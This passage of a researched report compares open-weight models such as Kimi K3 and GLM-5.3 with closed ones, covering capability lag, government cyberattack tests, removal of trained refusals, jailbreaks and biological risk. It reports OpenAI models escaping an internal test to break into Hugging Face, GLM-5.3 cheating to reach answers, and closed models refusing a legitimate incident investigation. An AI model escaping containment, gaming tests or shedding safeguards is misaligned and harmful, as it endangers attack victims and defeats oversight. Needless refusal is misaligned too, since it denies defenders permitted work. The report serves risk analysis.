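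The estimated lag depends most on the choice of test. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into its own index. Mozilla used the research organisation METR's measurements of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) repeated the subtraction for 18 tests and averaged the results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for hacking skills alone than most general measures give.

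| Measure | Open-weight models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index (Raschka) | K3, when its weights came out | 95 days |
| Epoch's index (Epoch AI) | Best available from January 2026, before K3 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch's index, unofficial early result (Mowshowitz) | K3 | About 6 months |
| Length of task completed (Mozilla) | Open models in general | About 4.4 months |
| Average of 18 tests (Dborin) | Best available up to June 2026 | Just under 5 months |

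The same lag in months also represents a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. Mowshowitz made this point about K3 when he wrote that the gap was fewer months than before "but the months are denser now". On METR's measure, the tasks that closed models can complete have doubled in length every five and a half months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)).

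Whether the gap is closing also depends on the test. In June, Dborin fitted a straight line to the lags on the Intelligence Index and projected that they would reach zero on 3 December 2026. But over the period the line was fitted to, the average lag across the 18 tests stayed almost flat. Much of the apparent catching up had come from coding.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no single set of benchmarks can answer that question over several years, because laboratories work on each test until every good model scores near the top and the test can no longer separate them. They instead divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and gave each its own tests. A closed laboratory opened each era with a large lead, and open models then copied the advance, taking about half as long as in the previous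 era. The trend is striking, but it rests on three cases and on their choice of models and tests. It also measures how fast open models reach the *first* closed model of an era, which is no longer the best closed model by the time they match it.

### Lambert's estimate and Mowshowitz's

Lambert wrote that K3 had reduced the lag from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. He based this on K3's rankings and on Moonshot's technical account, which he read as evidence that the lab was good at every part of building a model. DeepSeek had come close with R1 by adopting a new method, reasoning, before many American companies did. He thought distillation had contributed relatively little to K3. Moonshot had improved known ingredients such as data, algorithms and architecture, which should make it harder for the closed labs to win back their lead.

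Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and most likely six. He accepted that K3's benchmarks showed it was a serious model but expected it to do somewhat worse in practice. He attributed much of the improvement over K2.6 to size. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters, an increase Moonshot could not soon repeat. The early result on Epoch's index placed K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models.

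Mowshowitz also distinguished between two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge amount of text; in post-training, the developer uses examples and rewards to make it good at particular kinds of work. He thought K3 was close to the frontier in post-training, partly through distillation, and further behind in pretraining. He cited the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who judged K3's pretraining to be about eight months behind. Strong post-training on a weaker base could produce a model that does very well on familiar kinds of tasks and less well on unfamiliar ones, which fits K3's uneven results.

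Estimates of the gap also call for caution because they depend on release dates. A laboratory appears to fall a day further behind each day it releases nothing, then to catch up all at once when it releases a model. People tend to measure the gap just after a big open release, when it is smallest.

The two estimates overlap at four to five months, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about how far to trust public benchmarks. Raschka's 95 days is at the bottom of Lambert's range, and the Epoch result is consistent with Mowshowitz's best guess. None of these figures supports the claim that the closed models had lost their lead. Lambert doubted that the exact number mattered much for safety, since even nine months is very little time to prepare.

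### K3.1 Pro and the autumn releases

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, as it had promised. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, across hundreds of kinds of work. Independent results collected by Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* show that the extra training improved the model's ability to carry out long tasks far more than its results on tests of academic knowledge. Its score rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model completes practical jobs at a command line. It rose from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and from 23% to 25% on a test of research physics.

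K3's published weights could therefore support much more ability than K3 showed in July. Other people could in principle have given it similar training, though few have the computing power or the practice tasks. The result also partly answers Mowshowitz's point about size, since Moonshot greatly improved the model three months later without making it bigger.

K3.1 Pro seemed at first to have reached the frontier. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that Artificial Analysis had scored it at 55 on its index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The original K3 scored 44 on this version of the index, down from 57 in July, because the tests had become harder. That impression of K3.1 Pro changed four days later, when Artificial Analysis replaced the index with version 5.

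| Model | Score on 23 October | Score on version 5, 27 October |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |

Version 5 of the index widened the gap between the best closed and open models from 3 points to 12, though the models themselves had not changed. It draws 60% of its score from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train for, and this may have removed an advantage that K3.1 Pro had on public tests. It also gives science more weight, with 15% of the score coming from an added set of research tasks called Terminal-Bench-Science. On an early version of that test, Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 25 points below Opus 5.5, and a deficit of that size would account for nearly 4 of the 12 points. The wider gap therefore probably reflects a real weakness in scientific work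 as well as the problem Mowshowitz suspected, that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of Moonshot's models.

The closed companies kept releasing new models too. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the new index on 28 October, Artificial Analysis reported, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models followed in mid-November. By 3 December, the date on which Dborin's line would have reached zero, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points on the Progress Index, against 337 for K3.1 Pro. Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level on 1 September, 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December only because no stronger open model had appeared in the month since.

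People preparing for open models may find it more useful to count forwards from a closed release. Fable 5, the leading model when K3 appeared, came out on 9 June, and K3.1 Pro passed its score on 4 November. Open-weight models therefore took at most 148 days to match Fable 5.

Before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on the new index. Thinking Machines released the much smaller Inkling 2 Mini in November, and on 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, now the strongest American open model. Raschka put Ergo 175 days behind the closed frontier, at about the level of Fable 5. That places it roughly three months behind K3.1 Pro but ahead of the original K3, so an American business that wants open weights of K3's quality no longer has to get them from a Chinese company.

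## The cyberattack risk

An attacker who downloads a model like K3 still needs several things to succeed. The model must be capable of the work, which may mean finding a vulnerability (a software flaw that lets outsiders do things the developers never intended), writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), or moving through a network after the first break-in. It must also not refuse the request. The attacker needs a way to reach the target, such as a stolen password or a badly configured server. The target's defences must be weak enough, or its staff slow enough, that nobody stops the attack before it does damage.

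An attack fails if any of its requirements is missing, so releasing a model adds to the danger only where it supplies one that attackers lacked. Publishing weights can supply capability and willingness to help, but it doesn't give attackers access to a hospital's network or remove the hospital's security staff. Government testers have measured K3's capability and willingness, but their network simulation gave the model access at the start and included no defenders.

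### The official tests of K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests, one of writing exploits and one of attacking a network. UK AISI and CAISI could not run more tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3 before the weights were released.

The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks is built around a vulnerability from after 2023 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the vulnerability and has to turn it into a working attack, so the test measures how well it exploits flaws, not how well it finds them. An exploit usually develops in stages. The attacker first reaches the faulty code and crashes the browser, then gains the ability to read and write the browser's memory at will, then takes control of the order in which the browser executes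 instructions. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

K3 scored 32% without finishing an attack because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. TechInformed counts 16 capabilities on the way to arbitrary code execution. According to Zhipu's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), each task's result depends on which of these capabilities the model achieved, and the final score is the average over all 41 tasks. If the capabilities count equally, K3 averaged about five of the 16 per task.

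The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. UK AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model begins by scouting the network and breaking into web applications. It then steals credentials, moves from machine to machine, reverse-engineers unfamiliar software, and tampers with the system the company uses to build and distribute its own programs. Finally, it steals the data. The later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 of 32 has done less than half of the work.

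The institutes ran K3 through the network ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the more precise scores.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
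| Complete network attacks | None reported | 1 in 10 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

K3 was therefore the most capable open-weight model anyone had tested for cyberattacks, but it was still far behind the best closed models. The zero in the second row probably matters most to a criminal, because running code on someone's computer is a break-in, while crashing their browser is only a nuisance. A skilled attacker, who is already dangerous without K3, could still save time by starting from a half-finished exploit and completing it.

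The Decoder suggests a reason K3 did so much worse here than on general benchmarks. If Moonshot trained it partly on the outputs of Anthropic's models, as US officials allege, those outputs would have included few advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block requests for them. This explanation fits the results but is only a guess. Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on hacking than on programming and office work.

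K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations at any point in the evaluation. The institutes published this finding four days before the weights came out, so apparently no one had to retrain the model to get it to attempt them. CAISI had reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's safeguards.

### What one success in ten can tell

K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, which is the most alarming result in the assessment and also the least precise. Suppose its true chance of success is *p* on every attempt. One success in ten could occur by chance whether *p* is low or fairly high. A standard way to find the plausible range is to discard any *p* that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least this high, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least this low.

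At the low end, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls to 2.5% when

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.0025, or 0.25%.

At the high end, the chance of at most one success falls to 2.5% when

(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.445, or 44.5%.

K3's results over ten attempts are consistent with a success rate anywhere from 0.25% to almost 50%. The same calculation for the closed model, which succeeded six times, gives a range of 26% to 88%, so the two ranges overlap. Stronger evidence that K3 is weaker comes from the average number of steps and from ExploitBench, where a difference of 0 against 20 in 41 tasks is very unlikely to be luck.

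An attacker does not have to stop after one failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| True success rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 44.5% | 44.5% | 99.7% | Nearly 100% |

At the observed success rate of 10%, an attacker who kept trying would be more likely than not to succeed by the seventh attempt, so even an unreliable model can be a useful weapon.

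Real attempts are seldom independent, though. If attacking a network requires a skill that K3 lacks, running K3 fifty times won't help. Failed attempts also leave traces, and a company that notices them may fix the vulnerability before the next attempt. The formula therefore fits an attacker with many targets better than one who repeatedly attacks the same network. At a 10% success rate, an attacker with access to 1,000 networks as weak as the simulated one, and no preference among them, could expect about 100 successes.

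Few real networks are quite that weak. The simulation's designers built in a path for the attacker to find, and there are no defenders, defensive software or penalties for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded only that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" business systems by itself when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Plenty of clinics, schools and small firms might fit that description, but the test can't show how often K3 would succeed against them.

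Comparisons with the American models also need care. The institutes switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. The results therefore compare the models' capabilities rather than how much help a criminal could get from each one. The assessment did not test how easily attackers can get around the American models' filters.

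### The gap in hacking ability

Shortly before K3's weights came out, UK AISI measured the gap between open and closed models more thoroughly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used hacking tests and the usual comparison of release dates, and found a gap of 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests had put the gap at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

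The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). UK AISI graded the tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them, ranging from 18 that a data analyst might solve to eight that need more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

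The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, including The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. DeepSeek's model did worse on them than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier hacking model even when it was new. The lag of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to the best open model available, and others can be further behind.

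Attacks with open models also cost less. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. These figures are approximate because UK AISI ran the open models through hosts other than the developers. Fifty attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost around $2,300, which would hardly deter a criminal gang that expects a ransom.

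Some people who use open models for security work think the official tests understate the models' abilities. K3 uses many tokens, and it may have reached the 100 million limit before it ran out of things to try. GLM-5.2 can handle a security problem well at first, then lose track of it in a long session. Users can partly fix this by giving the model better software to work with. UK AISI accepts part of the criticism. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and says its setup "likely slightly underestimates" them.

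Raising the token limit alone doesn't seem to change how open models compare with closed ones on short tasks. When UK AISI raised it to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones. The objection is stronger for the long network attacks. When a model stalls in one, UK AISI can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or only the ability to carry out a long plan. If the problem is planning, other people may be able to fix it. Moonshot's extra training greatly improved K3.1 Pro at long tasks in general, and anyone with K3's weights and enough computing power could train K3 on attacks. Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI security at Meta and has since co-founded a security company, expects governments to do this. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, he discusses how states could turn models like GLM and Kimi into cyber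 weapons worth billions of dollars.

UK AISI promised to test K3 the same way as GLM-5.2 once it could get the weights. By early December, it had apparently published no such results for K3 or K3.1 Pro. The July assessment, with its two tests, is still the main official evidence on K3. The evidence on K3.1 Pro is mostly Moonshot's own claim that it curbed the model's hacking skills, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) repeated.

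### GLM-5.3

K3's weakness at writing exploits became much less reassuring in mid-August, when Zhipu, another Chinese company, announced GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Zhipu tested. Zhipu evidently considered this dangerous. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model, then released them to everyone.

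Zhipu produced those scores itself, but outside testers broadly agreed that the model was a large step up. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, an ability they say first appeared in Claude Mythos Preview in April. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) gives the figures as 50 working exploits in 410 attempts (12%) for GLM-5.3 and 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and had restricted Mythos Preview on the grounds that such abilities would spread. But Japan's AI safety institute, which has no such stake, found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

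The security company Irregular got more mixed results with GLM-5.3. The model succeeded at some multistage attacks, but in separate tests it broke its instructions and cheated to reach correct answers, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). High scores for this model may therefore need checking, although its disregard for rules is unlikely to deter criminals from using it.

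Barry put GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on an index that Epoch AI compiles from several hacking tests. Counting back from August, that matches a level reached before Mythos Preview, which seems to conflict with the near-tie in exploits. Both findings can be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at writing exploits and less good at the rest of an attack. In July, UK AISI had declined to predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump, but an open model did so in exploit writing within about five months of Mythos Preview.

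GLM-5.3 also lowers the marginal risk of K3. In July, K3 gave attackers a better open-weight model than GLM-5.2, at least for attacking weak networks. Since September they have had a stronger one in GLM-5.3, so withdrawing K3, even if that were possible, would protect hardly anyone.

### Whether access favours attackers or defenders

Bedor, on tombedor.dev, and the open letter that Microsoft and others signed argued that restrictions would leave defenders worse off. The letter added that open models let many teams find and fix flaws. Amodei, in his July statement for Anthropic, doubted that wide access favours defenders. His example was biology, where a defence against a new virus takes years to produce and distribute. Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw in a day, so the example doesn't settle whether wide access favours defenders against cyberattacks.

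A model that finds a flaw in a browser can help the browser's maker fix it or help an attacker exploit it. Defenders have some natural advantages, since they can examine their own code before anyone else sees it, and one fix protects every user who installs it. But attackers need to find only one flaw that defenders missed, and they can still exploit a fixed flaw against customers who put off the update.

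During that delay, attackers can use the defenders' own fixes against them. Developers of open-source software usually publish a fix in their public code before the finished update reaches users, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out what was wrong. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. Skilled humans have exploited it for years, but Lee (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 can do it cheaply. The model turned published fixes for Firefox into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had shipped. Mozilla's engineers could have the same model and still be too late, because updates take time to deliver. They would have to publish fixes later or ship them sooner.

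Defenders have also gained a great deal from AI, sometimes without open weights. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A restricted release like this gives defenders the tool some months before attackers have anything similar, which releasing the weights to everyone at once can't do. However, it excludes everyone the company doesn't select.

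Access to a closed model can also end without warning. When the US government forced the closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking it to reverse the decision. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes the letter's organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, who complained of a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". A team that had built its defences around downloaded weights could have kept using them.

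The best evidence that open weights help defenders comes from a July break-in at Hugging Face. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face happened to publish on the day Moonshot announced K3, describes the attack. An autonomous AI agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data processing to run code on one of the company's machines. It then gained more control of that machine, collected passwords and keys, and spent a weekend moving through several internal computer clusters. The agent accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered public models or datasets.

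The agent had left more than 17,000 recorded events for Hugging Face's staff to analyze. They first gave the records to leading closed models, which refused to work on them because the records were full of real attack commands and the providers' filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the records from going to another company.

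Hugging Face makes money from open models and signed the open letter, so it had an interest in publicizing the episode. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The episode supports the letter's claim that defenders need capable models they can rely on. It doesn't show that GLM-5.2's release did more good than harm, because nobody has counted the attacks that would have to be weighed against this one investigation.

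According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models. This could solve the problem of refusals for organisations that join before they need help. They would still have to send sensitive records to OpenAI's servers, and a small company without a security team may not think of applying until its network is under attack.

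Other tests suggest that Hugging Face's good results with GLM-5.2 weren't just luck. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reported that two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, found the model competitive at detecting vulnerabilities and investigating incidents. Their evidence didn't cover writing exploits, where the official tests found it weak. The best open models may therefore have been more useful to defenders than to attackers for a few months, but GLM-5.3's skill at exploits has probably removed that advantage.

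On the whole, Bedor and the letter are right that defenders suffer when they lose access to capable models, and Amodei is right that wider access doesn't necessarily help them more. The effect seems likely to vary with the defender. A large technology company can search its own code with the new models and release fixes quickly. A small hospital running old software gets little from a model it has no staff to operate. The one attack K3 completed was on a network similar to such a hospital's.

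### Attacks in practice

Actual attacks would be better evidence than simulations, but few of the known cases clearly involve an open-weight model. A group of OpenAI's closed models carried out the Hugging Face break-in after getting out during an internal cybersecurity test. Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible when it first wrote about the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the case shows what a strong closed model can do without its safeguards, which is some indication of what a future open one might do.

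A possible example came in August, when researchers at the security company Dream said that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. Open-source agents can run on either open or closed models, so the attack is not firm evidence against open weights unless the agents are known to have used an open model.

According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of known attacks does count against the most frightening predictions, since a wave of crippling attacks would have been hard to miss. But a month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for investigators to publish what they find. Attribution is also difficult. Hugging Face had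 more than 17,000 records of its attacker's actions and still couldn't identify the model it used. The developer of a closed model may have logs that identify the culprit, but an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on private machines leaves no such logs with anyone else.

The first large harms may also be less dramatic than a collapsing power grid. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe lists several ways attackers could use such models. Investigators have already documented two of them: writing the hidden programs that keep an intruder inside a network, and producing small scripts during an operation. He also expects attackers to search secretly for vulnerabilities no one else knows about, and to fine-tune open models for frauds in which a scammer befriends a victim for weeks before asking for money. Such fraud requires fluent, patient conversation, so K3's poor score on browser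 exploits would make no difference.

Western governments appear to be planning for attackers to have these tools. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could restrict powerful hacking abilities to trusted users. UK AISI likewise treats the time open models take to catch up with a new closed model as time for defenders to prepare. In July it estimated this at 4 to 7 months, and many organisations would struggle to replace an old server in that time.

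## Removable safeguards and the biological weapons risk

K3's refusals did not impede the official hacking tests, so an attacker would hardly have needed to remove them. Removal matters more for biology, because companies with closed models are especially cautious about it. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Claude Fable's readiness to refuse biology questions reflected Anthropic's worry about bioterrorism. An open-weight developer has to build any such caution into a model that strangers will run on their own machines.

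### What survives publication

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor accounts, ban users and run classifiers, which are separate programs that check questions and answers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that classifiers, monitoring and bans all require control over access to the model, so nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public. Trained refusals remain, but people who have the weights can often reverse them easily.

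| Safeguard | Closed model | Weights on a user's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Lasts | Lasts until someone supplies the missing material |
| Trained refusals | Work until a user finds a way round them | The user can also train them away |
| Classifiers on questions and answers | The developer runs them | Only if the user installs them |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer can act on what it sees | None |
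| Repairs after release | Reach every user | Reach only users who want them |

Moonshot runs K3 with a filter on its own service, but people who download the weights don't get that filter. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested the model through Moonshot's service and through another host that ran the published weights without a filter. One of the tests, WMDP-bio, uses 1,273 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge. Moonshot's filter returned empty answers to 93.1% of what the audit calls benign items from this test. Blocking nearly everything is crude, but it did keep the model from answering. Without the filter, K3 answered 88.9% of the test correctly.

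The audit also accidentally triggered OpenAI's monitoring. Agarwal used OpenAI's models for comparison and to grade answers, and two days after the first biology questions, OpenAI revoked the account's access for "prohibitive biological use". The user was a researcher, and the models had already answered the questions. But OpenAI did detect the activity, whereas nobody would have noticed the same questions going to K3 on a private machine.

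Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that bad actors could "trivially subvert" the safeguards of the time. Most people wouldn't have to remove the safeguards themselves, because Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions of advanced open models with the guardrails already taken out, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* CTC Sentinel (2026) reported that when Tech Against Terrorism tested whether abliterated models would help terrorists, it found almost no guardrails left.

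K3's size offers a little protection, since altering a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes more hardware than altering a small one, but only one group has to do the work and publish the result. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can also erode guardrails unintentionally, so a company that adapts K3 to its own documents may end up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests than the one it downloaded.

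### Why release is harder to correct than a jailbreak

Attackers can also bypass the safeguards on closed models. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. A determined attacker is therefore often choosing between an open model with no safeguards and a closed one with unreliable safeguards.

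xAI or Google can fix a jailbreak for every customer by retraining the model or adding a filter, but Moonshot can't fix the copies of K3 that people already have.

Developers also learn about dangers by watching how people use a model. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company blocked the conversations although no law required it to. If the scientists had been running K3 in their own laboratories, no company would have had conversations to review. Losing this oversight is a real disadvantage of open weights, though the five cases, while worrying, should not be counted as weapons programmes.

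### How GLM-5.2 and K3 handle dangerous requests

The best official evidence on an open-weight model's biological safeguards concerns GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and asked the model a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, including K3's predecessor K2.6, but much more often than the American models, and its answers contained more relevant detail than the American models' did. Publicly known jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

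CAISI tested the American models with their filters on, as the public uses them, so the comparison is between whole products, not just trained refusals. It graded whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would have counted against a model as much as a correct one. However, the results understate the problem because CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact. CAISI describes the findings as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

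The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks given to it by SaferAI, a nonprofit. (Dual-use work has both peaceful and harmful applications.) Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it. SaferAI also judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in hacking and biology.

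CAISI, by contrast, found that GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that clearly stated a malicious purpose. The two findings are compatible if the model mainly reacts to how a request is worded. When CAISI asked it to develop exploits without stating such a purpose, it never refused. This suggests that someone who describes a dangerous project in neutral terms can get help from GLM-5.2 without altering its weights. A refusal rate of zero on dual-use tasks isn't proof of recklessness, however, since many honest researchers do such work and would find Opus 4.7's refusals very frustrating.

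There is no comparable official evidence for K3. UK AISI and CAISI published only hacking results, and Moonshot seems not to have published any biological tests. The closest evidence is Agarwal's audit, which covers refusals in general. With no filter and step-by-step reasoning switched off, the published weights refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts and 4% of harmless ones. K3 also resisted a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about as well as OpenAI's older GPT-4o. The audit is a small project, and some figures in its list of runs don't match those in its text.

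K3 scored 88.9% on the biology questions, compared with 86.7% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and 85.0% for GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Because the test barely separates K3 from a two-year-old model, it can't show whether K3 gives attackers anything new.

One published trial examined people using K3 for a biological task. It appears in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which Reflection AI, a competitor, introduces its American open-weight model, Beam. The company asked 20 novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Ten used K3 and ten used Beam, and none did any laboratory work. The mean score was 6.6 with K3 and 0.4 with Beam.

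The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial can't show that K3 is the more dangerous model. Eight of the ten people using K3 and nine of the ten using Beam scored zero, so the whole gap comes from the other three. If those three would have scored something with either model, chance alone would put at least two of them in the K3 group half the time, because one of the two equal groups must get at least two. The trial does show that most of these novices made no progress with either model, at least on paper.

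### Amodei's argument about biology

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei used biology to illustrate his doubts about wide access. He worried that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus with pandemic potential into a weapon, using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and deliver Covid vaccines. Regulators authorised the first vaccine less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, but manufacturing and distributing enough doses took much longer, while the virus kept spreading.

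Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. A software company can fix many flaws in that time, but a vaccine manufacturer could do almost nothing. Even *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that argues for a strong presumption in favour of open source, concedes that human bodies are "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface".

The asymmetry seems real, but it doesn't follow that K3 is dangerous, and Amodei didn't say it was. His argument applies only to models that are "sufficiently capable". Attackers also had this advantage long before AI, because vaccines have always taken longer to make than outbreaks take to spread. Yet biological attacks by terrorists have been rare and mostly ineffective, so something else must have been holding attackers back. If they lacked knowledge, a capable open model could remove that obstacle. The model would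 matter much less if they lacked practical skill or access to materials, or if few people wanted to carry out such attacks.

### Whether models help people do the work

Building a biological weapon requires materials, equipment, the manual skill to carry out delicate procedures, and a way to avoid notice. A model can supply information and plans, and may be able to help when something goes wrong. Researchers can safely test how much this helps in a real laboratory by using harmless substitutes.

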